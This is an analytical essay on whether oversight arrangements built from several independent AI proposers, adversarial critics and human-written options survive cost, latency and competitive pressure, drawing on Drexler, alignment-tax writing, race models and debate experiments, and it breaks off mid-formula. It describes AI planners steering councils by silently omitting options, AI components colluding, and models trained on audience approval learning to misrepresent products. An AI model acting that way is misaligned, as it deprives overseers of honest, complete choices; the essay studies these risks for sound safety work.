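# Whether Independent AI Proposers, Critics and Human-Written Options Survive Cost, Speed and Competition

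## What the safeguard is and what it would mean for it to survive

Organisations increasingly ask AI systems to draw up plans as well as to answer questions. One proposal for keeping people in charge of such systems is always to have several independent systems each propose a plan, while other systems look for faults in the plans and people add their own options before choosing. This arrangement is a proposer-diversity safeguard, where a proposer is any AI system or person that puts forward a plan for someone else to accept or reject. The alternative is a single trusted planner, which is one AI system whose plan an organisation adopts without rival plans to compare it with.

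The safeguard uses more computation and more of people's time than a single planner does. A competitor with one planner may act sooner and charge less, and if that competitor does well, others have a reason to copy it. The safeguard could therefore work in a laboratory and still fall out of use.

### The three parts in one decision

Suppose a city on a tidal river needs a flood-defence plan for the next fifty years, and the council asks one AI system for advice. The system proposes river walls of three different heights, with accurate figures for the cost of each and the flood risk that remains. The council debates the heights and picks the middle one. It never considers buying farmland upstream and letting the river flood it, or moving the electricity substation to higher ground, because neither idea was on the list. The councillors made the final choice, but the AI system had already determined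 most of the outcome by listing only river walls.

Steering of this kind can happen without any false statement, so checking the facts will not expose it. It can also happen without bad intent. A system that learned from engineering records full of walls would tend to propose walls, while a system with aims of its own might leave out the farmland deliberately. The council's papers would look the same in both cases.

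Independent proposers protect against the missing option. If a second and a third system draw up plans without seeing the first one's work, one of them may include the farmland, and the council then learns that the first list was incomplete. The protection depends on how independent the systems are. If each overlooks the farmland 30% of the time and they err independently, all three overlook it in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 of cases, or 2.7%. If they always overlook the same things, the figure stays at 30%, and the council gains no protection by paying for the second and third systems. Mistakes that supposedly independent proposers make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and even a moderate amount of correlation removes much of the protection. If the systems behave identically in half of all cases and independently in the rest, all three overlook the farmland about 16% of the time.

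An adversarial critic is a system or person whose task is to find faults in a proposed plan. It usually catches omissions within the plan. For example, a plan for a flood wall may rely on a tide forecast that stops in 2050, or its cost estimate may ignore water pushed onto the district downstream because that district is outside the city boundary. A critic is less able to notice that a whole plan is missing, because nobody has given it that plan to examine.

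Human option generation means that people write their own plans, preferably before they see the AI's, because people who have already read three plans for a flood wall will probably propose a wall too. Residents may know that one underpass always floods first, or that the neighbourhood would gladly give up a car park for a basin. Human-written plans are the only part of the safeguard that can catch an omission shared by all the AI systems.

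### Drexler's open agency

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) clearly describes the AI side of the arrangement. Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, objects to what he calls the unitary-agent frame, which pictures advanced AI as one agent that holds goals, makes plans internally and then acts on them. In an open agency, people state a goal as a prompt, diverse generative models return diverse plans, and diverse critics help to select among them. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, under schedules and budgets, while independent monitoring guides revisions. Most plans are discarded. Each model must output its plan in a form that other components can act on, which makes the plan at least partly readable by people. Drexler regards a badly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection.

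Drexler restated the design around the turn of 2026 in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay that draws together two years of his articles. Competition plays a larger role in this version. Multiple AI systems compete to develop better options and sharper critiques, and humans choose with the help of AI advisers that point out problems and trade-offs. He models the design on ordinary large institutions, in which planning teams generate alternatives, decision-makers compare them and operational units carry out bounded tasks. He argues that adversarial roles, diverse training and limits on communication would disrupt any collusion among the AI components.

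Neither of Drexler's essays requires people to write full plans. People set goals, may supply sketches or precedents, and choose among plans. Human-written options are an addition to his design, and probably the most demanding one.

The unitary agent Drexler argues against both plans and acts, and at worst it conceals its plans and resists correction. A single trusted planner is milder, since it may just write a document that a council then approves, and this makes it more tempting to use.

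### The reply on cost, and what it leaves open

Drexler anticipates the objection that so many separate roles must be inefficient. He grants that a unitary agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks in which decisions follow one another quickly, such as playing a board game or driving a car. But he argues that building a factory or developing a drug requires many skills coordinated over time and people who can hold one another to account. He considers it a mistake to merge planning, decision, management, execution, reporting and auditing into one opaque process, because "the costs would be high, and any gains in simplicity would be illusory."

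Drexler asserts this without giving measurements, relying mostly on an analogy with human institutions. The analogy has some force, since companies do separate their auditors from their managers at considerable expense. But they do so partly because people tire, specialise and pursue their own careers, and a single AI model may have less need to divide its labour.

The second gap matters more for the safeguard. In his reply, Drexler defends separating the roles, but not having several systems in the same role. A city could keep planning, approval, construction and audit in separate hands, as he recommends, and still take its plan from one proposer. His reply gives the city no reason to pay for a second. Drexler notes that an open agency is a structure of roles, and that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of them. The structure alone therefore doesn't prevent one model from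 filling every role, although he repeatedly calls for diversity and independence, which clearly weighs against that arrangement.

The later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, comes closer to offering evidence by citing a 2024 observation by Berkeley AI Research that state-of-the-art results increasingly come from compound systems with several components. This counts against the idea that one undivided model always wins. But it gives little reason to think rival proposals will survive, because a compound system can have only one planner, alongside a search tool and a program that checks the planner's code.

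Drexler had already made a fuller argument about speed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He concedes that competition will push people to give AI systems direct control of tactical actions such as missile guidance and financial trading. But he argues that strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and often unclear criteria. A system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. People can also deliberate slowly over a strategy that allows a fast response. United States nuclear strategy, for example, developed over decades and provides for an immediate counterstrike. When time is short, he adds, a decision-maker could scan a menu of options and make a gut choice.

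The distinction between tactics and strategy is useful, and the flood plan is clearly strategic. The point about gut choice is weaker, because someone who picks from a list of options in seconds depends entirely on whoever wrote the list, and rival proposers exist to correct that weakness. Drexler also expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out. He may be right, but a mayor can keep the power to sign plans and still stop asking for a second one.

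In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt warmly recommends Drexler's work but lists questions on which Drexler says little. One is when people would want agents even though powerful alternatives exist. Another is what follows from the trend towards very large models that only a few companies can afford to build. If only two or three companies develop these models, there can be only two or three independent proposers.

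### Money, latency and attention

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of using AI in a safer way rather than a less safe one. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea and Paul Christiano with popularising it. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version if there is no tax, while at the maximum tax the safe version loses all performance.

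Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into lost performance, development effort and time to deployment in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the start of 2023. He also proposed a way to put a number on lost performance: count how much extra computation the safer system needs in order to match the other one. A system that must always generate two answers and keep the better one pays a tax of 100%. (Leike prices four attempts on a tenth of all tasks at 40%. By the same counting it should be 30%, since the developer would have paid for one attempt anyway.)

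Leike was writing about training models, but the safeguard is a way of using them, so the tax has to be divided differently, into money, latency and human attention.

The tax in money is the simplest to calculate. Suppose each of *n* proposers costs as much to run as the single planner, and each of *m* critics reads every plan at a fraction *k* of the cost of writing one. The tax, as a fraction of the single planner's cost, is then (*n* − 1) + *n* × *m* × *k*. With three proposers, two critics and a *k* of one fifth, it is 3.2, or 320%. A city that used the full arrangement for only one decision in twenty would pay an average of 16% more, if all its decisions cost about the same to plan.

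How much a 320% tax matters depends on how much of the total budget it applies to. Leike warns that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers of AI services can easily switch supplier. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he adds that the products also differed in other ways. But he also gives an example where a large tax makes little difference. If a task costs 1% of a project, a 1,000% tax on it raises that share to only 11%. Flood defence is similar. If one AI plan costs £1,000 in computation and the wall costs £200 million, the safeguard adds £3,200, which is too little for any council to give up the safeguard. But a firm that sells the plans themselves would see its computing bill more than quadruple.

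Latency is the time from asking for a plan to having one ready to act on. Proposers can work in parallel, so a third one adds its full cost but no delay unless it is slower than the other two. Critics have to wait for the plans, and the council has to wait for the critics. People can write their own options while the AI systems are running, and should, so that they don't see the AI's plans first. In the flood case, the AI systems might finish within an afternoon and the residents' workshops within three weeks, so the workshops would account for nearly all of the latency.

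Leike's list does not include the attention the safeguard requires from councillors, which may be harder to reduce than anything on the list. Three plans with two critiques each make nine documents where there used to be one, before counting the residents' proposals. Cheaper chips do not give councillors more time to read. The council could ask an AI system to summarise all nine, but then one system would again decide what the councillors see.

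### Which kind of competition threatens it

A disadvantage is dangerous only if rivals can exploit it. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) distinguishes three ways an AI system can keep up with its rivals. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as they do, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it can be ready as soon as they are or not much later. The relative importance of these varies by situation, and Kokotajlo sketches some extreme cases. If one project's AI suddenly improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage, almost only timing matters, and a rival system with twice the capability at half the price loses if it arrives 100 days late. If AI systems spread through the world economy over decades, cost and performance matter most. In a long strategic struggle between powerful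 factions, the quality of an AI's advice matters much more than its price.

The safeguard clearly costs more, but it could either improve or worsen performance. Kokotajlo counts speed as part of performance, so the added delay counts against the safeguard, but rival plans and hard criticism might also lead to better decisions. If they do, a faction in the strategic struggle should want the safeguard for selfish reasons, even if it costs four times as much.

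Date-competitiveness depends on who is using the safeguard. A city can assemble the arrangement from systems already on the market, but a developer well ahead of the field has no equally capable outside system to use as an independent proposer. The developer can wait for a rival to catch up, bring in weaker proposers, or run several copies of its own model and accept the correlated errors. Waiting is the most damaging of these options in a race, so the safeguard is weakest where one actor has the most powerful system.

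Kokotajlo also argues, more hopefully, that in any race where cutting a corner gains very little, only extremely intense competition will force everyone to cut it. A break-even calculation could estimate how large the saving must be to force competitors to follow.

### Four possible fates

"Survive" could mean several things. Ten years after the council adopted the safeguard, an optimist and a pessimist could see the same facts and still disagree about whether it had survived.

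The council may have kept the safeguard. Separately developed systems still draw up the plans and still fail on different cases. Critics sometimes get a plan changed or withdrawn. Residents write options first, and the council occasionally picks one.

The council may instead have replaced the safeguard with a cheaper form that gives the same protection. It might use one planner for routine drainage and call in rival proposers for anything above a certain budget, or commission a second plan for a random sample of decisions without telling the first planner which ones. This would be a kind of success, as long as the cheaper form still brought the farmland to the council's attention.

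Survival in name only is harder to detect. The three proposers may have become nearly identical, perhaps because one supplier bought the others or because all three vendors now build on the same underlying model. Or the proposers may still differ, but nobody reads the alternatives. Either way, the council's records would still show three plans for every decision and a signature under each choice.

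Finally, the council may have dropped the safeguard and switched to a single trusted planner, though not necessarily because of competition. If ten years of records showed that the extra plans never improved a decision, dropping them might be reasonable, at least for a council that worried mainly about a planner overlooking something by mistake rather than having aims of its own.

The hardest distinction is between a cheaper form of the safeguard and one that survives in name only, because both look like reduced versions of the original. Planting an omission is a better test than checking whether the proposers agree, since good independent planners should agree when a decision is easy. An auditor could take an old case with a known good answer, have one proposer leave that answer out, and see whether another part of the arrangement restores it. An auditor could also insert a serious flaw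 into the top-ranked plan and count how many councillors notice. A city might pass such a test for its flood defences and fail it for its traffic lights, so the verdict has to apply to a type of decision rather than the whole organisation.

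## What models of competition predict

When a road bridge closes without warning, a freight company has to re-route several hundred lorries. It can get a plan from one AI system within minutes. It can also get plans from two other systems, have critics review all three, and ask its drivers and dispatchers to write their own routes before they see the AI plans. Rival carriers are re-planning at the same time, and some customers with chilled goods will move to whichever carrier responds first.

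### A break-even rule

A company that looks only at its own accounts will keep the safeguard if

*s* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c* + *v* × *d*

Here *L* is the total loss that a bad plan causes everyone it affects. The chance of a bad plan is *p*₀ with the single planner and *p*₁ with the safeguard. The company bears a share *s* of the loss, and the rest falls on other people, such as the residents of a village that now has lorries outside its school. The right-hand side is the alignment tax, with the delay converted into money: *c* is the direct cost of the safeguard, *d* is the delay in hours and *v* is what an hour of delay costs the company.

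Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bad plan costs $1 million in total, the safeguard lowers its probability from 2% to 1%, and the company bears 30% of the loss. The safeguard costs $450 and takes five hours, and each hour costs the company $1,000. The company's expected gain is 0.3 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $3,000, and its cost is $450 plus $5,000, or $5,450. The company therefore drops the safeguard, even though it reduces the expected total loss by $10,000.

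If the company leaves out the drivers and dispatchers, the extra AI proposers and the critics cost $50 and take 12 minutes, for a total cost of $250 including the delay. Assuming they deliver half of the risk reduction, the company gains $1,500, so it keeps them. Adding the drivers and dispatchers back would bring another $1,500 but cost $400 in staff time and $4,800 in delay.

This suggests the hypothesis that companies under competition would drop human-written options first, because people account for nearly all of the delay. The company in the example would still compare three AI plans, and would lose only the routes that none of the AI systems had thought of.

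Whether the hypothesis holds depends on *s* and *v*. With the other numbers unchanged, each part of the safeguard survives as long as an hour of delay costs less than the amount in the table.

| Share of the loss the company bears | Limit for the human part | Limit for the AI part |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $21 an hour | $2,250 an hour |
| 30% | $229 an hour | $7,250 an hour |
| 60% | $542 an hour | $14,750 an hour |
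| 100% | $958 an hour | $24,750 an hour |

At every share, a company keeps the AI part and drops the people over a wide range of values of time. It keeps both when time is worth less than that, and switches to a single trusted planner when time is worth more.

In the bottom row, even a company that bore the whole loss would drop the human part at $1,000 an hour. Society can still be better off keeping it, because an hour of delay can cost the company more than it costs society. When a customer leaves for a faster carrier, that carrier gains the business the company loses. If $800 of the $1,000 is business that changes hands in this way, the delay costs society only $200 an hour. The human part then costs society $1,360 and saves it $5,000. Competition can therefore remove a worthwhile safeguard by raising *v*, even when *s* is 100%.

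The hypothesis fails where decisions are large and slow. Suppose building the wrong flood defences would cause a £200 million loss, of which the council would bear 30%. Residents' workshops that cut the chance of this by half a percentage point are worth £300,000 to the council. If they take three weeks, they pay for themselves unless each week of delay costs nearly £100,000. It can even make sense to drop the extra AI systems before the human-written options. If the freight company's extra systems are near copies of the first and lower the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, they are worth $30 to the company but cost at least $50, so it should drop them whatever its time is worth. It would still keep the drivers' routes if its time were worth $100 an hour.

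### Races for a prize

Race models try to work out how the value of time in a race depends on what rivals do. Most of them describe companies that build AI rather than companies that use it to plan, so they apply to the safeguard only where it slows a company down and speed helps decide who wins.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of a race to build AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

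If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team weighs a better chance of winning against a higher risk of disaster. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *e* times the safety level. Lowering safety also adds ε to the chance of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. More teams increase the danger because a team's own carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and a team with more rivals wins less often, so it has less reason to be careful.

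The result changes when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then take risks, and when there are many teams the winner is rarely weak. If *e* is 0.5 and μ is 5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and about 1.3% with five. If μ is 1, so that cutting corners matters about as much as skill, adding teams again raises the chance of disaster. For the safeguard, a high μ corresponds to a market in which a better plan beats an earlier one.

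In the University of Chicago model, set out in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety instead of choosing a safety level. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though success has a negative expected value. In an article from the university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

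Extra money always speeds up the race, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, a richer one may be able to afford both speed and safety. A company with spare money can also pay for the safeguard's extra proposers more easily than one that is struggling to stay solvent. But money buys computation more readily than people's time, so it would help the AI part of the safeguard more than the human part.

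In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn reached a different conclusion about the number of players. Each player in the model chooses how few restrictions to place on its technology, which for AI means how much the system may do independently. The player with the fewest restrictions determines the risk for everyone, and each player's chance of winning rises as it removes restrictions. A player more cautious than its rivals therefore lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restriction. The player that values winning most determines which levels can last.

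With more competitors, loosening the safeguard slightly is less likely to change who wins. The benefit from loosening is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five, so Polborn finds that a two-way rivalry can be the most reckless. This result holds only if the prize is small compared with the harm. The equilibrium condition implies that a third player makes matters worse if winning is worth more than avoiding the catastrophe. Theory therefore gives no general answer on whether more competitors threaten the safeguard.

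Polborn's model is the closest to the human part of the safeguard, because its choice variable is the AI's independence. But its pessimistic result depends on a catastrophe that harms everyone. If one carrier sends its lorries down the wrong road, most of the harm falls on that carrier and the people along the road, so a carrier avoids some harm by being more careful.

### Separating the share of harm from the value of time

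Race models usually combine two reasons for a company to hurry. It does not bear all the harm it risks causing, and it gains by beating its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these reasons, which makes it possible to compare the effects of *s* and *v*.

The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stake of all three, so each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds (*s* = 1/3 in the break-even rule). Each month saved is worth 2.75% to a lab (*v* in the rule), a little because money arrives sooner and much more because the lab's odds of winning a commercial prize improve. A lab will therefore accept another month of delay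 only if it reduces the cumulative danger by three times as much, about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all three labs would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25%.

Removing the two reasons one at a time gives four cases. The table shows the probability of catastrophe in each.

| | Each lab counts a third of the danger | Each lab counts all the danger it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed helps to win the prize | 75% | 33% |
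| Speed does not affect the prize | 12% | 6% |

In this model, removing the reward for speed helps more than making each lab take into account all the danger it adds, though each helps a great deal. The inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 75% and an 18-month racing period from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The table shows how the two forces multiply each other, but not how strong either is in the real industry.

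Gan's model also suggests that, without a limit on speed, faster racing could offset some of the safety gained from critics and extra proposers. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%, but the risk would fall further if the labs did not respond by racing faster. Similarly, a freight company that trusts its critics might start using AI plans for decisions it used to leave to people.

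The two 2026 models differ on what one careful company can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer path, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's baseline, rivals do not respond to a small act of restraint and only partly follow a large one. Whether they slow down or speed up depends on how large the prize is relative to the value every lab keeps regardless of who wins. A company that publicly promises to consult its drivers therefore can't assume others will do the same.

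According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), shared danger does not slow rivals down when coming second means a very large loss, because a catastrophe that would strike them all alike cancels out of each one's decision about when to move. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and both lose everything if a disaster occurs while the more advanced firm is ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. The firms race forever when the danger is low, but when it is high, perpetual racing cannot be an equilibrium, and the leader pauses for safety to catch up, even if each firm cares only about itself. A firm loses less by pausing in this model than in a race to be first, because profits flow continuously instead of going to a single winner.

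Fudenberg and Koh find that firms struggle to sustain a slower pace if they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues had found that information usually increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close behind can only tempt a team to cut corners. Carriers deal with each other repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better. However, a carrier can see how quickly a rival answers customers but can't see whether the rival asked its drivers first, so firms can skip asking drivers without outsiders noticing.

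Similarity between AI systems adds to the pressure to deploy early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to deploy an AI product now or test it first. A firm bears only part of the harm from an unsafe product, and the first to deploy wins a larger share of the market. The more similar the two technologies are, the more likely both firms are to deploy too early. This is because a firm whose product turns out to be safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, which makes the head start more valuable. Similarity also makes a second AI proposer less useful, since it would make the same mistakes. In the model, competition can also cause firms to deploy too late, because if testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to deploy and reveal whether the technology is safe.

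All of these models assume that companies calculate their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people into a simplified race. In each round, paired participants chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players with a 90% ceiling were no more careful than those with a 60% ceiling, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

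Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80% to 90% higher if their opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks. These patterns come from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, done after the preregistered hypotheses failed, so another experiment should test them. But participants often chose the unsafe option even though they bore all of their own risk, equivalent to an *s* of 100%. If managers behave in the same way, making companies pay for more of the harm will protect the safeguard less than the break-even rule implies, and news that one competitor has dropped the safeguard could weaken it more than a slow rise in the value of time.

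### The argument that agents outcompete tools

So far the safeguard has been slower but has produced better plans. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* disputes that the plans will be better. It compares tool AIs, which only give people information to act on, with agent AIs, which act for themselves, and argues that agents will outcompete tools on both speed and intelligence.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the time saved by speeding up one step is limited by that step's share of the total. In the freight example, the human part takes 4.8 of the five hours. If the AI systems become ten times faster, the full safeguard still takes over 4.8 hours, while a company without the human part goes from 12 minutes to just over one minute. The human part takes no longer than before, but once customers are used to answers in about a minute, each of those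 hours probably puts the company using it at a greater disadvantage.

People may also stop improving the result. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, strong human players chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later they picked among moves the program suggested. By around 2007, teams increasingly won because of the opposing team's human errors, including clicks on the wrong square. In terms of the break-even rule, the human contribution to *p*₀ − *p*₁ fell to zero and then became negative, at which point using human input would be a mistake even if it were free and instant.

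The comparison with chess is limited because chess has a fixed goal, which a system can pursue without consulting anyone. Whether lorries should pass the school or take a road that adds forty minutes depends partly on what people want. An AI system can find shorter routes than any driver and still have no information about the village's festival on Saturday or its residents' preference for traffic at night.

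Gwern argues that a system learns and reasons better when it can choose its own actions, such as which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to think. This favours agents over passive tools, but not one agent over three. The essay also mentions a result from queueing theory that supports adding a second proposer. Joining the shorter of two queues greatly cuts the longest waits compared with picking one queue at random, and a third or fourth option adds little more. The comparison with plans is loose, because anyone can see which queue is shorter, while it may take years to learn which plan was better.

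In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Thinking Complete, 2019), Richard Ngo makes a related case against Drexler's earlier picture of many specialised AI services. Ngo doubts that complex tasks divide neatly. Writing an essay about someone's ideas, for example, requires a general impression of them that changes as one writes, and it is hard to see how separate services could share it. If many services need the same mental faculties, merging them should be more efficient. Ngo also expects a system to be uncompetitive if people must be able to understand each component and its connections, because systems that learn their own internal structure already outperform hand-designed ones.

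This is a strong argument against dividing one plan among many specialists. It is weaker against rival proposers, because each can be a unified system that writes a whole plan, and the company only has to compare finished plans. Human-written options are more vulnerable. Ngo argues that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it. Few boards would apply that reasoning so strictly to their chief executive, but they might apply it to drivers who spend five hours drawing routes.

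Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure to adopt them never goes away. The last two concerns are also reasons to buy second opinions, so they could preserve the safeguard's independent AI proposers and critics in companies that have otherwise handed their planning to agents.

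### The argument that competition rewards alignment

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for finding bad behaviour. His main example is Petri, an AI auditor that holds long, realistic conversations with another model and tries to provoke deception, flattery, sabotage and other faults. A separate model scores the results, and developers can then work to improve the score as they would any other measure of quality. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while capabilities rose. He reports progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but treats xAI as an exception. He adds that the trend may not hold for much more capable models.

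A fall in measured misalignment across several competing companies is evidence against the simplest race-to-the-bottom model. It doesn't show that competition caused the fall, since these companies also employ people who care about alignment for its own sake.

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue formally for a similar conclusion. They consider a user who consults several AI providers with different goals, and assume that some weighted mixture of those goals comes close to the user's, even if no single provider's goals do. In their example, a doctor consults several medical models, each favouring its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant drug company sponsors a model, the biases cancel out on average, and under further conditions the doctor does nearly as well in equilibrium as with one perfectly aligned model.

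Providers' biases do not cancel out if they all lean the same way. Drug companies' models might all be biased toward drugs over changes in diet, and no combination of them would correct that. Shared goals cause the same problem as correlated errors, and human-written options are a way around it.

Collina and colleagues prove that competition to be chosen still protects a user who tests every provider for a while and then relies entirely on the best. This makes the outlook for the safeguard less clear. The arrangement saves most of the continuing cost, and a company could use a single planner for daily work while keeping the others as rivals for its contract. But during the trial, the user must be able to judge how well each provider serves the user's real interests. In a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) show that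 the protection also depends on providers tailoring their policies to each user. When each provider has to offer every user the same policy, some equilibria leave users with no useful information, unless a stronger condition on the providers' goals holds.

Gwern and Rinehart differ on whether buyers can see the quality that the safeguard protects, so they could expect opposite results even if they agreed about how hard companies compete. If an audit reveals bad behaviour before the sale, a careless supplier loses customers, so it bears more of the harm and *s* rises. If buyers see only price and speed, *s* stays low and the faster system wins. Petri can detect a model that lies or sabotages its work, but a planner that truthfully describes three routes and leaves out the fourth shows none of the faults that Rinehart names.

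Even if Rinehart is right, the safeguard might not survive. Better-aligned planners make fewer bad plans, which lowers *p*₀ and leaves less for the safeguard to prevent. Suppose competition cuts the risk in the freight example from 2% to 0.5%, and the safeguard would still halve it. The company's gain from the full safeguard falls from $3,000 to $750. The company would still keep the AI part, which gains it $375 and costs $250, but would be even less likely to keep people. Dropping them might then be sensible, if the audits measured everything that people would have caught.

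### Why harm to human ends is weakly priced

A market can punish a harm only if somebody notices it, traces it to a product and buys something else. People often don't notice when a planner omits a good option, though they would quickly notice if it sent lorries into a river. Suppose it sends them through a village and never mentions a route that avoids it. The goods still arrive, the customer pays and the company sees a plan that worked. The villagers hear the noise, but they are not the planner's customers and don't know there was another route.

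This makes the effective value of *s* lower than the legal or financial share suggests. Suppose the freight company would bear 30% of the loss but recognises only one in five bad plans. It then acts as if it bore 6%. The full safeguard is worth $600 to it, and the AI part, which costs $250, is worth $300. If it recognises only one in ten, the AI part is worth $150, and the company drops that as well.

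Buyers may also prefer the harmful product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users by reinforcing the messages the audience preferred. They told the models to stay truthful. After training on the audience's comments as well as its choices, a Llama model won about 56% of sales comparisons against its original version, and the share of its sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. A Qwen model won 57.5% of comparisons on social media, while its rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

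Most of the absolute rates were small, and Llama's disinformation on social media fell instead of rising. The simulated audience may also differ from a real one, though human judges who compared 925 pairs of the Llama model's sales pitches also preferred the trained version, 56% of the time. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears the harm from such messages, while the organisation that sends them answers for it only if a court finds it liable. An AI planner that competes for approval could learn by the same process to offer plans that please a manager on first reading.

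In real use, people can also approve of AI responses that don't serve their interests. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Some users sent personal messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it because the words did not feel like their own.

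Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what users did afterwards, and they acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect a real wish to defer. Either way, a company that uses user ratings to improve its product gets little warning of this kind of harm, and high ratings may encourage the behavior that causes it. Managers who choose an AI planner are also users who rate what they see, and they may well prefer a planner that decides for them to one that gives them three alternatives.

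Much of the evidence about whether the safeguard is worth paying for comes from using it. Each time a driver's route beats the AI's, the company learns something about *p*₀. Once it stops asking drivers, it stops finding the better routes that the AI missed, so its records begin to suggest that the AI misses very little. A manager who reviews the decision a year later will probably conclude that dropping the drivers was right, even if it was wrong.

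## Experiments on the cost and value of extra AI proposers and critics

The break-even rule depends on how much the safeguard lowers the chance of a bad plan, and the freight example used an assumed figure. Many experiments since 2023 could help replace that assumption. They have several AI models answer the same question, read one another's answers or review one another's work. These experiments measure cost and latency well but benefit much more narrowly, because nearly all of them use questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems and multiple-choice science questions. A planner could answer all of those questions correctly and still steer a council towards river walls.

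### Voting, debate and merging

In a vote, software sends the same question to one model several times, or to several different models, and returns the most common answer. A model generates text partly at random, so its reasoning and answer can differ between runs. No run has access to another's output.

A debate also starts with several agents answering alone. (An agent here is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation.) In the next round, the software shows every agent the others' answers and reasoning, and each agent keeps or changes its answer. After a fixed number of rounds, often three, a vote decides the result.

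In merging, which researchers call mixture-of-agents, several models answer separately, and then another model reads all the answers and writes a final one.

The separate answers in a vote most closely match independent proposers. A debate adds something like adversarial critics, but each agent has its own proposal to defend while it judges the others. Merging answers resembles the AI summary of the flood plans and has the same weakness. No person chooses between plans in any of these set-ups.

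Computing costs depend on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula that converts the cost of a debate into a number of single answers. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, they write *KT* answers. From the second round on, each agent also reads the *K* − 1 answers that the others wrote in the previous round, which makes (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1) extra readings. Let *r* be the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes, with the question making up the rest. The debate then uses as many tokens as

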